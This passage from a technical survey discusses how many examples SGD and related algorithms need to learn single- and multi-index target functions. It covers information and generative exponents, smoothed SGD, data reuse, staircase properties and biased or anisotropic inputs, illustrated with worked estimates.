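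For p = 1, doubling m takes about dm² examples, which grows from about 1 at the start to d at the end, so the total is of order d. For p = 2, every doubling takes about d examples, and getting from 1/√d to a constant takes about ½ log₂ d doublings, so the total is of order d log d. For p = 3, each doubling after the first needs a quarter as many examples as the one before. With d = 1,000, raising m from 0.032 to 0.063 takes about 750,000 examples out of a total of about 1,000,000.

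Ben Arous and colleagues call the period before m reaches a constant size the search phase, and the period after it the descent phase. Their theorem makes the heuristic argument precise. For p above 2, online SGD finds v with about d^(p−1) examples, up to a factor of (log d)², and with far fewer examples its alignment stays close to zero throughout. The number of examples needed is proportional to d for p = 1, and is d times a power of log d for p = 2. The descent phase takes at most on the order of d examples for every p, so when p is 2 or more and d is large, the search phase uses almost all of the data.

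The proof also has to control noise along v itself, which the four steps leave out. This noise accumulates like a random walk, and Ben Arous and colleagues limit the step size to keep it smaller than the starting alignment. They also assume that m > 0 at the start, which is true of half of all random starts. The sign doesn't matter for even p, but for odd p a start with m < 0 drifts towards m = 0, where the signal vanishes if p is 3 or more.

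Their simulations with d = 3,000 largely match the theorem's prediction. They trained on up to 300,000 examples for z² and up to 90 million for He₃, and in both cases SGD used nearly all of them in the search. The length of the search varied widely between runs. When training started at m = 0.5, 1.5 million examples were more than enough for either function, and all the runs followed almost the same curve.

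### What the exponent leaves out

The information exponent p depends on which Hermite coefficients are nonzero, but not on their size. For example, the target He₃(z)/√6 + 0.01z, whose cubic term has mean square 1, has p = 1 because of its small linear term. At alignment m, the linear term contributes 0.0001 to the slope and the cubic term contributes 3m², which is 0.003 for a typical start when d = 1,000. The search therefore begins much as it would with p = 3, and the linear term contributes more than the cubic term at the start only once d exceeds 30,000. Results stated in terms of p describe how the number of samples needed grows with d for a fixed target, and they can be misleading at any particular d.

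Knowing f also matters. If the learner trains a different function g, each c_k² in the loss becomes the product of the degree-k coefficients of f and g. SGD then gets a signal only from the degrees that f and g share, and this signal can have the wrong sign. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the terms of degree 2 and 4 push the alignment with v in opposite directions, so SGD stops at an alignment of 0.71. If g is linear and f is He₂, the loss is flat and SGD moves at random indefinitely. A ReLU neuron without a bias has no cubic term, so labels from He₃ give it no signal. Wider networks with varied biases can avoid such mismatches because some of their neurons will have the missing terms.

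Rescaling the weights after every step is unusual in practice. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, removed the rescaling for a single ReLU neuron trained with correlation loss. The change in alignment then also depends on the length of w, so they had to track the components of w along v and perpendicular to v jointly. For standard Gaussian inputs, they recovered the rates of Ben Arous and colleagues, given bounded labels, a positive initial alignment and a link function whose leading terms suit the ReLU.

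*Online Learning and Information Exponents* (2024) shows that larger batches reduce the number of steps one-pass SGD needs without changing the total number of examples, up to a batch size that depends on p and d. Beyond that size, one-pass SGD needs more examples.

### The logarithm at exponent 2

For p = 2, online SGD is already within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. To study whether reusing the data removes that factor, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared one-pass SGD with gradient descent on the whole training set, using clean labels, in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*.

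With labels (v·x)² and the correlation loss, reusing examples does not help. Gradient flow on the whole set converges to the leading eigenvector of the average of yxxᵀ, and a single extreme example can determine this eigenvector. If d and the number of examples are both 1,000, the largest label is typically around 11. The squared length of an input is about 1,000, so that one example contributes about 11,000 to the sum in its own direction, while all the examples together contribute about 3,000 in the hidden direction. The eigenvector aligns with the hidden direction only when the number of examples is at least of order d log d, which is also what online SGD needs.

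Capping the quadratic function at a constant removes the extreme labels. Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch training then reaches constant alignment with v from order d examples, whereas one-pass SGD on the same capped function still needs order d log d at step sizes up to about 1/d. For squared loss and a small starting vector, they also prove that gradient descent recovers v exactly, up to its sign, from order d examples in order log d steps. Full-batch training saves only a factor of log d, about 7 for d = 1,000, but it does so on a nonlinear problem without any change to the loss.

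### Smoothed SGD and the correlational limit

For p above 2, there is much more room for improvement. Damian and colleagues used smoothed SGD to reduce the number of examples from d^(p−1) to about d^(p/2). Smoothed SGD replaces the gradient at w with an average of gradients at many weight vectors w + λr, rescaled to length 1, where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The average is over weights, not data, so each step still uses one fresh example.

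The smoothing radius λ can be as large as d^(1/4). That is 5.6 for d = 1,000, which puts the sampled weights about 80° away from w. It may seem odd that looking so far away helps, but the effect is easy to calculate for He₃. Smoothing replaces the term m³ in the loss with the average of (m + λ r·v)³/λ³. Since r·v has mean zero and mean square about 1/d, this average is

(m³ + 3mλ²/d)/λ³,

and its slope in m is 3(m² + λ²/d)/λ³. The division by λ³ weakens the signal, but it weakens the noise in the gradient by the same factor. What remains is the extra term λ²/d. At a typical start m² is 1/d, so the signal becomes 1 + λ² times as strong relative to the noise, which is about 33 times for d = 1,000. The advantage fades once m reaches about d^(−1/4), or 0.18, and from there ordinary SGD needs no more than about d^(p/2) further examples.

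The full theorem gives about d^(p/2) + d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, for an excess loss of ε. Damian and colleagues ran experiments with Hermite polynomials of degree 3, 4 and 5 and d between 256 and 8,192. They fitted the number of examples to a power of d, and the exponent was close to p/2 each time.

No method based on correlational queries can do much better, if the usual translation from queries to examples holds. In high dimensions, a huge number of directions can have pairwise alignments of about 1/√d or less, up to logarithms. Two targets with the same link function He_p, scaled to mean square 1, have correlation mᵖ when their directions have alignment m, so the correlation for these directions is at most about d^(−p/2). By the counting argument used for parities, the learner therefore needs either a tolerance as small as about the square root of this correlation, d^(−p/4),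 or an exponential number of queries. Setting the tolerance to 1/√n gives n of order d^(p/2). Damian and colleagues derived such a bound in 2022 for a specially chosen class of polynomials, and the 2023 paper extends it to every link function with exponent p.

The table ignores constants and logarithms, except for the factor log d at p = 2.

| Link function | p | Online SGD | With d = 1,000 | Smoothed SGD | With d = 1,000 |
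|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, ReLU, z³ | 1 | d | 1,000 | not needed | – |
| z², \|z\| | 2 | d log d | 7,000 | not needed | – |
| He₃ | 3 | d² | 1,000,000 | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| He₄, z²exp(−z²) | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000,000 | d² | 1,000,000 |

For He₃, plain online SGD needs about 1,000,000 examples, smoothed SGD about 32,000, and an exhaustive search over directions about 1,000. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d³, or a billion, so even plain SGD needs far fewer examples because it has to find only one direction.

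The limit of d^(p/2) applies only to correlational methods. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that, for polynomials such as He₃, transforming the labels first can reduce the number of samples needed to nearly d. The relevant measure is then the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce.

Damian and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that ordinary mini-batch SGD can reach d^(p/2) without explicit smoothing. They reason that SGD's noise moves the weights around, so over longer periods training follows a gradient averaged over nearby weights. This would require a well-chosen step size and batch size.

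### Does the limit bind plain SGD?

Neither kind of lower bound fully describes SGD as people run it. The d^(p−1) bound from Ben Arous and colleagues applies to SGD's actual noise, but it assumes rescaled weights and steps no larger than about d^(−p/2). If steps may be as large as 1/d, their argument rules out only learning from fewer than about d^(p/2) examples. The correlational bound makes no such assumptions, but it lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradient.

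Barzilai and Shamir object to that adversary and collect several problems that are much easier for SGD than a query bound predicts.

In the simplest example, the input is d random bits, each 1 or −1, and the learner must find which bit equals the label. With d = 1,000, the chance that any wrong bit agrees with the label on 20 examples in a row is about 0.1%, so 20 examples are nearly always enough. The number needed grows like log d, and earlier work by Amid and Warmuth shows that SGD on squared loss achieves this with a sparsely connected two-layer network. But Barzilai and Shamir prove that if each query returns a vector, such as a gradient, with an error of length up to τ, a learner may need τ²d/2 queries, so either the number of queries or the required precision must grow polynomially with d. The bound doesn't reflect SGD's success here because it measures only the length of the error.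 The average of the informative vector yx/√d has length only 1/√d, so an adversary can easily erase it. Real sampling noise spreads over all d coordinates, so the correct one still stands out.

Another example is finding a hidden direction v from noisy matrices, each equal to vvᵀ plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry. A query bound suggests that this takes about d² observations, but gradient methods need only about d. Training starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is tiny enough for an adversary to cancel, but random noise does not cancel it. For estimating the average of random d × d matrices in operator norm, the query bound suggests a number of observations polynomial in d, while the actual number is again of order log d.

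The query bound is too pessimistic in all of these cases, so a proof about SGD has to work with the noise SGD actually has. The bound may still be correct for single-index models, where plain SGD is known to do worse than d^(p/2) under the restrictions above.

### A random walk with a weak drift

Barzilai and Shamir give such a proof by comparing training with a random walk. The idea is easiest to see for one neuron with weights w.

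1. The gradient on example t is aₜxₜ, where aₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to w·xₜ. After T steps, the weights are the starting weights minus η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T).
2. If the aₜ were fixed numbers of size about 1, this sum would be a Gaussian random walk with no preferred direction. Its length would be about η√(Td) and its component along v about η√T. The alignment would therefore stay near 1/√d no matter how long training ran.
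3. In reality aₜ depends on xₜ, which adds a small systematic drift towards v. While the alignment is m, this drift is at most of order ηm^(p−1) per step, or ηTm^(p−1) in total.
4. The drift becomes noticeable when it exceeds the random component η√T, which requires T to be about 1/m^(2(p−1)). With m = 1/√d, that is d^(p−1) steps.

The exponent is the same as before, but the argument works without keeping w at a fixed length. It also allows much larger steps, up to about 1/√d instead of d^(−p/2). For p = 3 and d = 1,000, this limit is a thousand times higher, and a single step at the limit can move w by a distance comparable to its length.

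The comparison fails if a few rare examples cause most of the movement. To rule this out, the theorem uses a gradient condition number κ, which is based on the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs of the network's first linear layer, before any activation. κ is the square of an upper bound on this derivative's length, divided by the derivative's smallest mean square in any direction at any step of training. If aₜ is always 1 or −1, then κ = 1. If aₜ is 100 on one example in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, its mean square is still 1, but κ is 10,000. The theorem bounds the alignment by roughly √(κ·width·r/d), where r is the number of hidden directions, so the bound is informative only if κ is much smaller than d.

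For two-layer networks with common activations, including the ReLU, GELU and sigmoid, Barzilai and Shamir prove that κ stays bounded. They conclude that on single-index targets SGD needs on the order of d^max(p−1, 1) examples, up to logarithms, before its loss improves noticeably. The exponent includes a maximum because even p = 1 requires about d examples. The bound hardly depends on the network's width, which may be a large power of d.

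A second version covers targets with several hidden directions and any network whose first layer is linear, including deep ones. For example, if the target is a product of r bounded, smooth functions with mean zero, each depending on a different perpendicular direction, its information exponent is at least r, so for r ≥ 2 SGD needs at least about d^(r−1) examples. But d must be much larger than the width, and the theorem assumes that κ is bounded. Skip connections and normalisation may help to keep κ bounded in practice, though nobody has proved this in general.

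The condition seems to separate ordinary networks from artificial ones that learn parities by running another algorithm. In the artificial networks, the gradients of some neurons vanish at certain points of training, which makes κ infinite, so the lower bound does not apply. Whether κ is large only for such artificial networks is an open question.

### Periodic targets

A target with a low information exponent can still be hard to learn. One example is sin(u·x), where the unknown vector u has length √d. This function oscillates rapidly along u, like the zigzag networks in the cryptographic hardness proof for one hidden layer. Its information exponent is 1, but its linear coefficient is √d·exp(−d/2), about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for d = 100. The other low-degree coefficients are similarly tiny or zero, so the gradient contains almost no information about u.

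Earlier work showed that gradient methods fail on such targets if an adversary perturbs the gradients slightly. Barzilai and Shamir prove that standard SGD fails even without these perturbations. With a two-layer network of polynomial width and a step size of at most 1/d, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps, with high probability. This holds even if the network's activation is the sine function, so that every neuron has the right form and only needs the right weights. Other algorithms can learn these targets efficiently when the labels are clean.

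The theorem applies only above some unspecified dimension. The number of steps in the theorem is about 22,000 for d = 1,000, which is a short training run, and more than 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000. The result therefore rules out polynomial-time learning as d grows but is weak at moderate sizes.

### What the lower bounds assume

The concrete bounds for single-index and periodic targets require standard Gaussian inputs, random starting weights of the usual size, fresh examples and a batch size of one. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples. The target must also be bounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover He₃. It does cover z²exp(−z²), for which the bound is about d³ steps.

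These bounds also assume the correlation loss, which is a more important restriction. The general theorem requires the average gradient to be small whenever the alignment is small. This condition usually fails for squared loss with unconstrained weights, because the gradient term that does not involve the label does not vanish when w and v are perpendicular. This term changes the length of the weights and the size of the residuals. The theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers squared loss, but only for a single neuron with a weight vector of fixed length and a known link function.

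The difference between the losses matters for networks whose output weights are also trained. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that a layer-by-layer version of SGD can avoid the dependence on p for some targets, even with squared loss and fresh examples, if the output layer's learning rate is large enough.

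## How squared-loss training can beat the correlational limit

A learner that transforms the labels before computing correlations can avoid the correlational limit of about d^(p/2) examples. SGD on squared loss doesn't transform the labels, but small changes to the training procedure can have the same effect.

### Why transforming the labels helps

When the clean labels are y = He₃(v·x), where He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, a label above 2 requires v·x above 2, and a label below −2 requires v·x below −2. These large labels therefore always have the same sign as v·x. Smaller labels tend to have the opposite sign. Among inputs with label 1, for example, v·x averages about −0.4. The two effects cancel exactly when each input is weighted by its label, so the average of yx is zero.

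Ignoring the small labels removes the cancellation. If we replace every label above 2 with 1, every label below −2 with −1, and all others with 0, the average of the new label times x is 0.11v plus sampling noise. The signal, 0.11v, is as long as the noise after about 4d examples. For d = 1,000 that is 4,000 examples, whereas online SGD needs on the order of 1,000,000.

Powers of the label also work, and SGD can produce them. The square of the target is

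He₃² = He₆ + 9He₄ + 18He₂ + 6,

so the squared labels have information exponent 2. The cube has a linear term, since the average of y³x is 324v, so the cubed labels have exponent 1. Cubing is less efficient than the cut-off because a few very large labels dominate the average, and the signal matches the noise only after about 110d examples.

### The generative exponent

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced the generative exponent p*, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. It also gives an equivalent definition that is easier to check, in which p* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of He_k(v·x) over inputs with the same label is nonzero for some label value. The definitions agree because a learner can replace each label with the corresponding average.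 The correlation between the new labels and He_k(v·x) is then the mean of the squared averages, which is positive.

He₃ has p* = 1. An even function cannot have p* = 1, because v·x and −v·x give the same label. For polynomials, p* is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even.

For some other functions, no transformation of the label lowers the exponent. The target z²exp(−z²), where z = v·x, has both exponents equal to 4. Each label below the maximum comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. For example, the label 0.303 comes from z² = 0.5 with probability 60% and from z² = 1.76 with probability 40%. The average of z² given this label is therefore 1, the same as its average over all inputs. The same is true for every label, so no function of the label correlates with z² − 1.

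Transforming the labels can also reveal structure that squared loss on the original labels misses entirely. Damian and colleagues give the example y = ξ(v·x), where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The average label is 0 at every input, so no correlational query can detect v. But the average squared label at x is (v·x)², which gives p* = 2.

Damian and colleagues showed that efficient statistical query algorithms need at least about d^(p*/2) examples when p* is at least 2, under the usual translation from queries to examples. They also constructed an efficient algorithm that needs about d^max(p*/2, 1) examples, but it does not train a network.

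### Two steps on the same example

SGD can transform labels by using an example twice. When the output of a neuron σ(w·x) is small compared with the labels, the residual is close to −y. Up to constant factors, one SGD step then adds ηyσ′(s)x to the weights, where s = w·x.

1. The step changes the neuron's weighted sum on this example from s to s + η‖x‖²yσ′(s). For Gaussian inputs ‖x‖² is close to d, so the change is about ηd·yσ′(s).
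2. A second step on the same example uses the slope at the new weighted sum. It moves the weights along yσ′(s + ηd·yσ′(s))x, so the label now also appears inside σ′.
3. Expanding in powers of ηd turns the factor in front of x into

yσ′(s) + ηd·y²σ″(s)σ′(s) + ½(ηd)²·y³σ‴(s)σ′(s)² + …

The first term is the ordinary correlational one, and the others contain higher powers of the label. If the second step used a fresh example instead, the weights would not yet depend on that example's label, so the label would appear only once, as a multiplying factor.

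Dandi, Troiani and colleagues used this effect in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) to disprove a 2023 conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz that reusing data could not improve on d^(p/2). They trained the hidden layer on a single batch of size proportional to d. If some polynomial transformation gives the labels exponent 1, two gradient steps on squared loss are enough to reach a constant alignment with v, but no fixed number of steps is enough for even targets.

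The simulations used one ReLU neuron with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples. On He₃, the neuron aligned with v after two steps on the same batch but did not align when trained on fresh batches. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a ReLU neuron without a bias gets no signal from He₃ labels on fresh examples. On He₄, neither method worked.

Targets that are even functions need many more steps, but not many more examples. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, analysed an algorithm that draws one example at a time, takes two steps on it and discards it. It reaches constant alignment for every polynomial target, even or not, with on the order of d(log d)² examples. Some established optimisers have a similar structure. Extragradient methods take a trial step and then recompute the gradient on the same data, and sharpness-aware minimisation does the same with a trial step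 that increases the loss.

Alignment alone does not give a good predictor. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can also reach a small expected squared loss, using about d^max(p*−1, 1) examples up to logarithmic factors. For polynomials, this number is nearly proportional to d. Their version of SGD trains the hidden layer on reused examples and then fits the output layer. The neurons have randomly chosen polynomial activations.

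Ordinary training showed the same advantage in their experiment, which trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on He₃ labels using squared loss. Gradient descent that reused one fixed batch reached a low test error with roughly d examples. Online SGD had not found the direction even when given on the order of d² examples.

The table gives the approximate number of examples for d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms.

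| Target | p | p* | Online SGD | Two steps per example | Statistical query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He₃ | 3 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| He₄ | 4 | 2 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z²exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

### The step size decides which exponent applies

Each further power of the label in the expansion comes with another factor of ηd. If η is too small, the transformed labels are present in the gradient but too weak to matter. Tsiolis and colleagues calculated where the change happens. Let p_k be the information exponent of the k-th power of the target. Up to logarithmic factors, and if the activation has suitable terms, the number of examples needed is the smallest of the values

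(ηd)^(−2(k−1)) · d^max(p_k − 1, 1)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the degree of the activation. Here η is the size of the first step on each example and can be at most about 1/d. The second step has its own step size, which the formula assumes to be as large as the analysis allows.

For He₃ the exponents p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 3, 2 and 1, so the candidates are d², d/(ηd)² and d/(ηd)⁴. Since ηd is at most 1, the cube never improves on the square by more than logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, the formula gives:

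| First step size η | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 0.00003 or less | 1,000,000 |

The threshold in the last row is d^(−3/2), which is also the largest step size in the theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues for p = 3, so just taking each of their steps twice would gain nothing.

Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to obtain squared labels while moving the hidden weights only once per example. Their alternating SGD gives the neuron an output weight, which starts at 1. For each new example, the algorithm first changes the output weight to 1 + ηyσ(s). It then uses this new value in the gradient for w, which becomes

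yσ′(s) + ηy²σ(s)σ′(s),

times x. If η is large enough, the second term dominates the search for v. For He₃, the number of examples is about d² as long as η is below d^(−1/2), then falls in proportion to 1/η², and is nearly linear in d when η is close to a constant.

The simulation used d = 50, with He₃ as both the target and the activation of a single neuron. The number of examples needed for an alignment of 0.5 stayed flat up to a critical η and then fell at about the predicted rate. Without constants, the predicted number at d = 50 falls only from 2,500 to 50, so the simulation tests the shape of the transition better than the growth with d.

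Ordinary backpropagation does not produce the extra term, because it computes the gradients for both layers from the old weights. Alternating SGD also resets the output weight to 1 for every example, and it helps only if squaring lowers the target's information exponent. Deeper networks can produce higher powers in the same way, but the theorem for them requires hard-to-verify assumptions about the activations.

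### Full-batch gradient flow

Full-batch gradient flow reuses the whole dataset throughout training, but the best proven bounds for it on squared loss still depend on the information exponent, as Tsiolis and colleagues point out. Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, and the extra terms in the two-step expansion vanish as η goes to zero.

An example's effect on its own prediction can still build up over many tiny steps. With n training examples, each example shifts its own weighted sum by about t(d/n)yσ′(s) after a short training time t (the step size times the number of steps). This shift is not negligible when n is comparable to d. For a similar reason, Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on the training loss to learn the same directions as their two large steps, but they did not prove it.

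The weak bounds may come from the proof method. Kovačević and colleagues note that proofs for full-batch training typically need the training-set gradient to be close to the true gradient at all weight vectors at once, which takes more examples than following one run on fresh data. On their capped quadratic, full-batch training saves a factor of log d. Label transformations cannot explain this saving, because the function is even and its exponent therefore stays at 2 under every transformation. The gain appears only in an analysis of many passes.

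### Other losses and the best possible rate

A different loss function transforms the labels directly. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) studies targets that depend on only a few input coordinates. With squared loss, gradient queries are no more powerful than correlational ones, but with some other losses they are much more powerful. For example, when the network's output is zero, the gradient of the absolute error depends on the label only through its sign. For He₃ labels, the average of sign(y)x is about −0.44v, so even the first gradient reveals the line on which v lies.

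For targets with p* above 2, transforming the labels is not enough to reach the statistical query limit, because taking two steps per example still requires about d^(p*−1) examples. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen and colleagues closed this gap with an algorithm that combines a label transformation with gradients at randomly perturbed weights, much like smoothed SGD. It trains the hidden layer of a two-layer network to align closely with v, using about d^max(p*/2, 1) examples for every p*. In their simulation with the target z²exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

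The algorithm can also exploit sparsity. If only k coordinates of v are non-zero, and k is well below √d, about k^p* examples are enough. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and p* = 4, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

### Several hidden directions

In a multi-index model, the label depends on the input through r hidden directions instead of one. A learner can then find the directions in stages and use the early ones to find the rest. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, illustrate this with

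y = s₁ + s₁s₂s₃,

where sᵢ is the sign of vᵢ·x and the three directions are perpendicular. Finding all three at once requires the cubic term and about d^1.5 examples. But the term s₁ correlates with a linear function, so about d examples are enough to find v₁. Once s₁ is known, subtracting it from the label and multiplying by s₁ leaves s₂s₃. This correlates with a quadratic function, and again about d examples suffice.

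*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the generative exponent to this setting. At each stage, the learner may transform the label together with the input's components along the directions it has already found. The generative leap, k, is the highest degree that any stage requires. About d^max(k/2, 1) examples are enough for a spectral algorithm, and tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data fail with substantially fewer.

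The leap is at most 2 for polynomials, intersections of half-spaces, and ReLU networks of any depth, with or without biases. The hidden directions of any fixed ReLU network can therefore be found from a number of examples proportional to d. This is compatible with the cryptographic hardness results, where the network grows with d. The constant in front of d can also be huge. Damian and colleagues give a target with r directions and a leap of at most 2, and conjecture that the constant for this target grows exponentially in r.

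Networks can match this dependence on d in some cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that layer-by-layer gradient descent on a two-layer network learns many polynomials that depend on several directions in the input, using roughly d examples. The hidden layer needs enough steps to remove sampling noise, but too many steps turn every neuron towards the strongest direction, and the network misses the others.

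This theorem transforms the labels using the loss's slope at output zero, and requires the transformed labels to correlate with a quadratic function in every hidden direction. For squared loss the slope is −2y, which just rescales the labels, so the theorem covers only targets whose original labels already have such correlations. This excludes He₃.

### Targets that remain hard

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues constructed smooth, bounded link functions with every possible generative exponent p*. With p* = 10 and d = 1,000, the d^(p*/2) bound is 10¹⁵ examples, although an exhaustive search over directions would need only about 1,000. The bound is strong evidence of hardness, but it does not prove that every efficient algorithm needs that many examples. For noiseless labels |v·x|, for example, lattice-based methods need fewer examples than the limit conjectured for noisy labels.

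Parities remain hard even when the label is transformed. If the label is the sign of the product of r perpendicular projections, it takes only two values, so any transformation only shifts and rescales it. The generative leap therefore stays at r.

A target can also be hard to learn because it combines many easy parts. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) considers sums of d^γ polynomials, each with its own direction and a generative exponent of at most 2. For any fixed γ > 0, the number of examples that statistical query methods need to learn such a sum can grow as an arbitrarily high power of d.

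High exponents are fragile when the number of directions is fixed. Damian, Lee and Bruna proved that almost every linear change of the hidden coordinates then lowers the generative leap to 2 or less. With one direction, such a change rescales z = v·x. The target cz²exp(−cz²) has generative exponent 4 when c = 1, where its scale exactly matches the variance of the Gaussian inputs. For any other positive c, the largest labels come from inputs with z² close to 1/c instead of 1, so large labels correlate with z² − 1 and the exponent drops to 2. If c is close to 1, this correlation is weak, so the problem may remain about as hard as before at moderate d.

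## Changing the input distribution: uneven data and chosen training sets

Much of the difficulty of learning parities and targets with a high information exponent comes from the unusual symmetry of balanced bits and standard Gaussian inputs. The same targets can be easy to learn when the inputs are uneven.

### A parity on biased bits

The label is the parity of k out of d independent ±1 bits, each with mean b instead of 0, so each bit equals 1 with probability (1 + b)/2. The label times a relevant bit is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, so its average is b^(k−1). The label times an irrelevant bit is a product of k + 1 bits, so its average is b^(k+1). Both averages are 0 when b = 0, but they are about 0.134 and 0.086 when b = 0.8 and k = 10.

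A learner can therefore average yxᵢ for each bit i and keep the bits whose average exceeds the midpoint, 0.110. It makes a mistake only if sampling error moves an average by 0.024 or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such errors, about 32,000 examples are enough to classify all 100 bits correctly with 99% probability. This number grows only logarithmically with d, so about 47,000 examples are enough for 10,000 bits.

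The gap between the two averages is b^(k−1)(1 − b²). It is small if the bias b is too low, because b^(k−1) is then tiny, or too high, because the relevant and irrelevant bits then look alike. The gap is largest, about 0.74/k, when b² = (k − 1)/(k + 1). The number of examples needed then grows like k² log d, which is polynomial even for a parity of half the bits.

Another way to see the effect is to write each bit as its mean plus a fluctuation, xᵢ = b + uᵢ. A parity of three bits becomes

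x₁x₂x₃ = b³ + b²(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + b(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃.

The bias has added linear and quadratic terms, and these give SGD something to start from.

### Staircases and leaps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which low-order terms SGD needs when the bits are balanced. Any function of a few ±1 bits is a weighted sum of products of those bits. The function has the merged-staircase property if the products in its sum can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has this property, but x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its only product adds three bits at once. Methods with fixed features need on the order of d³ examples to learn either target.

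Abbe and colleagues analysed one-pass SGD on squared loss for very wide two-layer networks whose hidden weights move substantially during training. They proved that order d examples can be enough only if the target has the property. They also proved that, for targets with the property, order d examples are enough for almost all choices of the coefficients, though some symmetric targets are exceptions.

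The leap measures how far a target is from a staircase. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define it as the smallest k for which the target's products can be ordered so that each adds at most k new bits. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 4, and adding the term x₁x₂ lowers the leap to 2. On Gaussian inputs, products of Hermite polynomials replace products of bits, and each new variable counts as many times as its degree, so He_k(v·x) has leap k, the same as its information exponent.

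The paper conjectures that online SGD on squared loss, with a standard fully connected network, needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps for almost all coefficients. For d = 1,000, that is about a billion steps for x₁x₂x₃x₄, but only about a thousand for the full staircase that ends in the same product. The proof covers only Gaussian inputs, a restricted class of targets, and two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained layer by layer with projected gradients. It shows that SGD learns the variables group by group, provided that the leaps grow during training.

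Ordinary online SGD behaved similarly in a simulation with 100 bits. The target was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each including all the bits in the previous one. The test error fell in stages, with long plateaus while SGD searched for the next four or five bits.

A parity on biased bits is a staircase when written in terms of the fluctuations uᵢ, so its leap drops from k to 1. The size of the coefficients still matters, as it does with the information exponent. For k = 10 and b = 0.1, the linear coefficients are 10⁻⁹.

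### Shifting the mean of Gaussian inputs

A non-zero mean has the same effect on Gaussian inputs. If it moves v·x by μ, the target f(z) becomes f(z + μ), where z is again a standard Gaussian. For the cubic Hermite polynomial,

He₃(z + μ) = He₃(z) + 3μHe₂(z) + 3μ²z + μ³,

so the information exponent falls from 3 to 1. Even z²exp(−z²), which stays hard under every transformation of the labels, becomes easier. With μ = 1, its correlation with z is about −0.23.

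Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved that this is typical. They draw the mean of the inputs at random from a standard Gaussian and show that the linear coefficient is then unlikely to be small, with a single bound that covers a broad class of link functions. If the learner knows f, a two-stage version of SGD finds v from order d(log d)² examples, whatever the information exponent. It succeeds with probability just under 1/2, because half of random starts point away from v. The learner needs shifted inputs for the first stage and centred inputs for the second. If f is unknown, their guarantee for a ReLU network requires order d² log d examples. For targets that depend on a few ±1 bits with randomly shifted means, SGD on a two-layer ReLU network needs order d² examples.

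Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that hard targets are rare. However, their perturbation moves the mean of every coordinate by about one standard deviation, which is not a small change. It also does not help with the rapidly oscillating target sin(u·x), where u has length √d. A shift changes only the phase of the sine, so the linear coefficient is still at most √d·exp(−d/2). The theorem excludes such cases by keeping the link function fixed as d grows.

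### Unequal variances and rotational symmetry

Real inputs often vary much more in some directions than in others. Braun and colleagues studied centred Gaussian inputs of this kind, again with one ReLU neuron and correlation loss instead of squared loss. Unequal variances don't change the information exponent p, but they can reduce the dimension in the bound d^(p−1). If v is among the directions with the largest variance, an effective dimension replaces d in the bound, up to slowly growing factors. The effective dimension is the sum of all the variances divided by the largest one.

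Suppose that 10 of 1,000 coordinates have variance 1, the others have variance 0.01, and v involves only the first 10. The effective dimension is then about 20, so for p = 3 the number of examples falls from order 1,000,000 to order 400. Fewer examples are needed because training starts with a higher correlation between w·x and v·x, typically about 0.22 for random weights w, compared with 0.03 when the variances are equal.

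Plain SGD gets this benefit without estimating the variances. A version that rescales the weights to length 1 at every step can fail unless the rescaling takes the variances into account. In a simulation with the target He₂, d = 1,000 and 40,000 examples, learning was much faster when the variance along v was seven times the variance in the other directions. The theorem does not cover the case where the inputs barely vary along v. In that case, Braun and colleagues expect that estimating the variances and correcting for them would work better.

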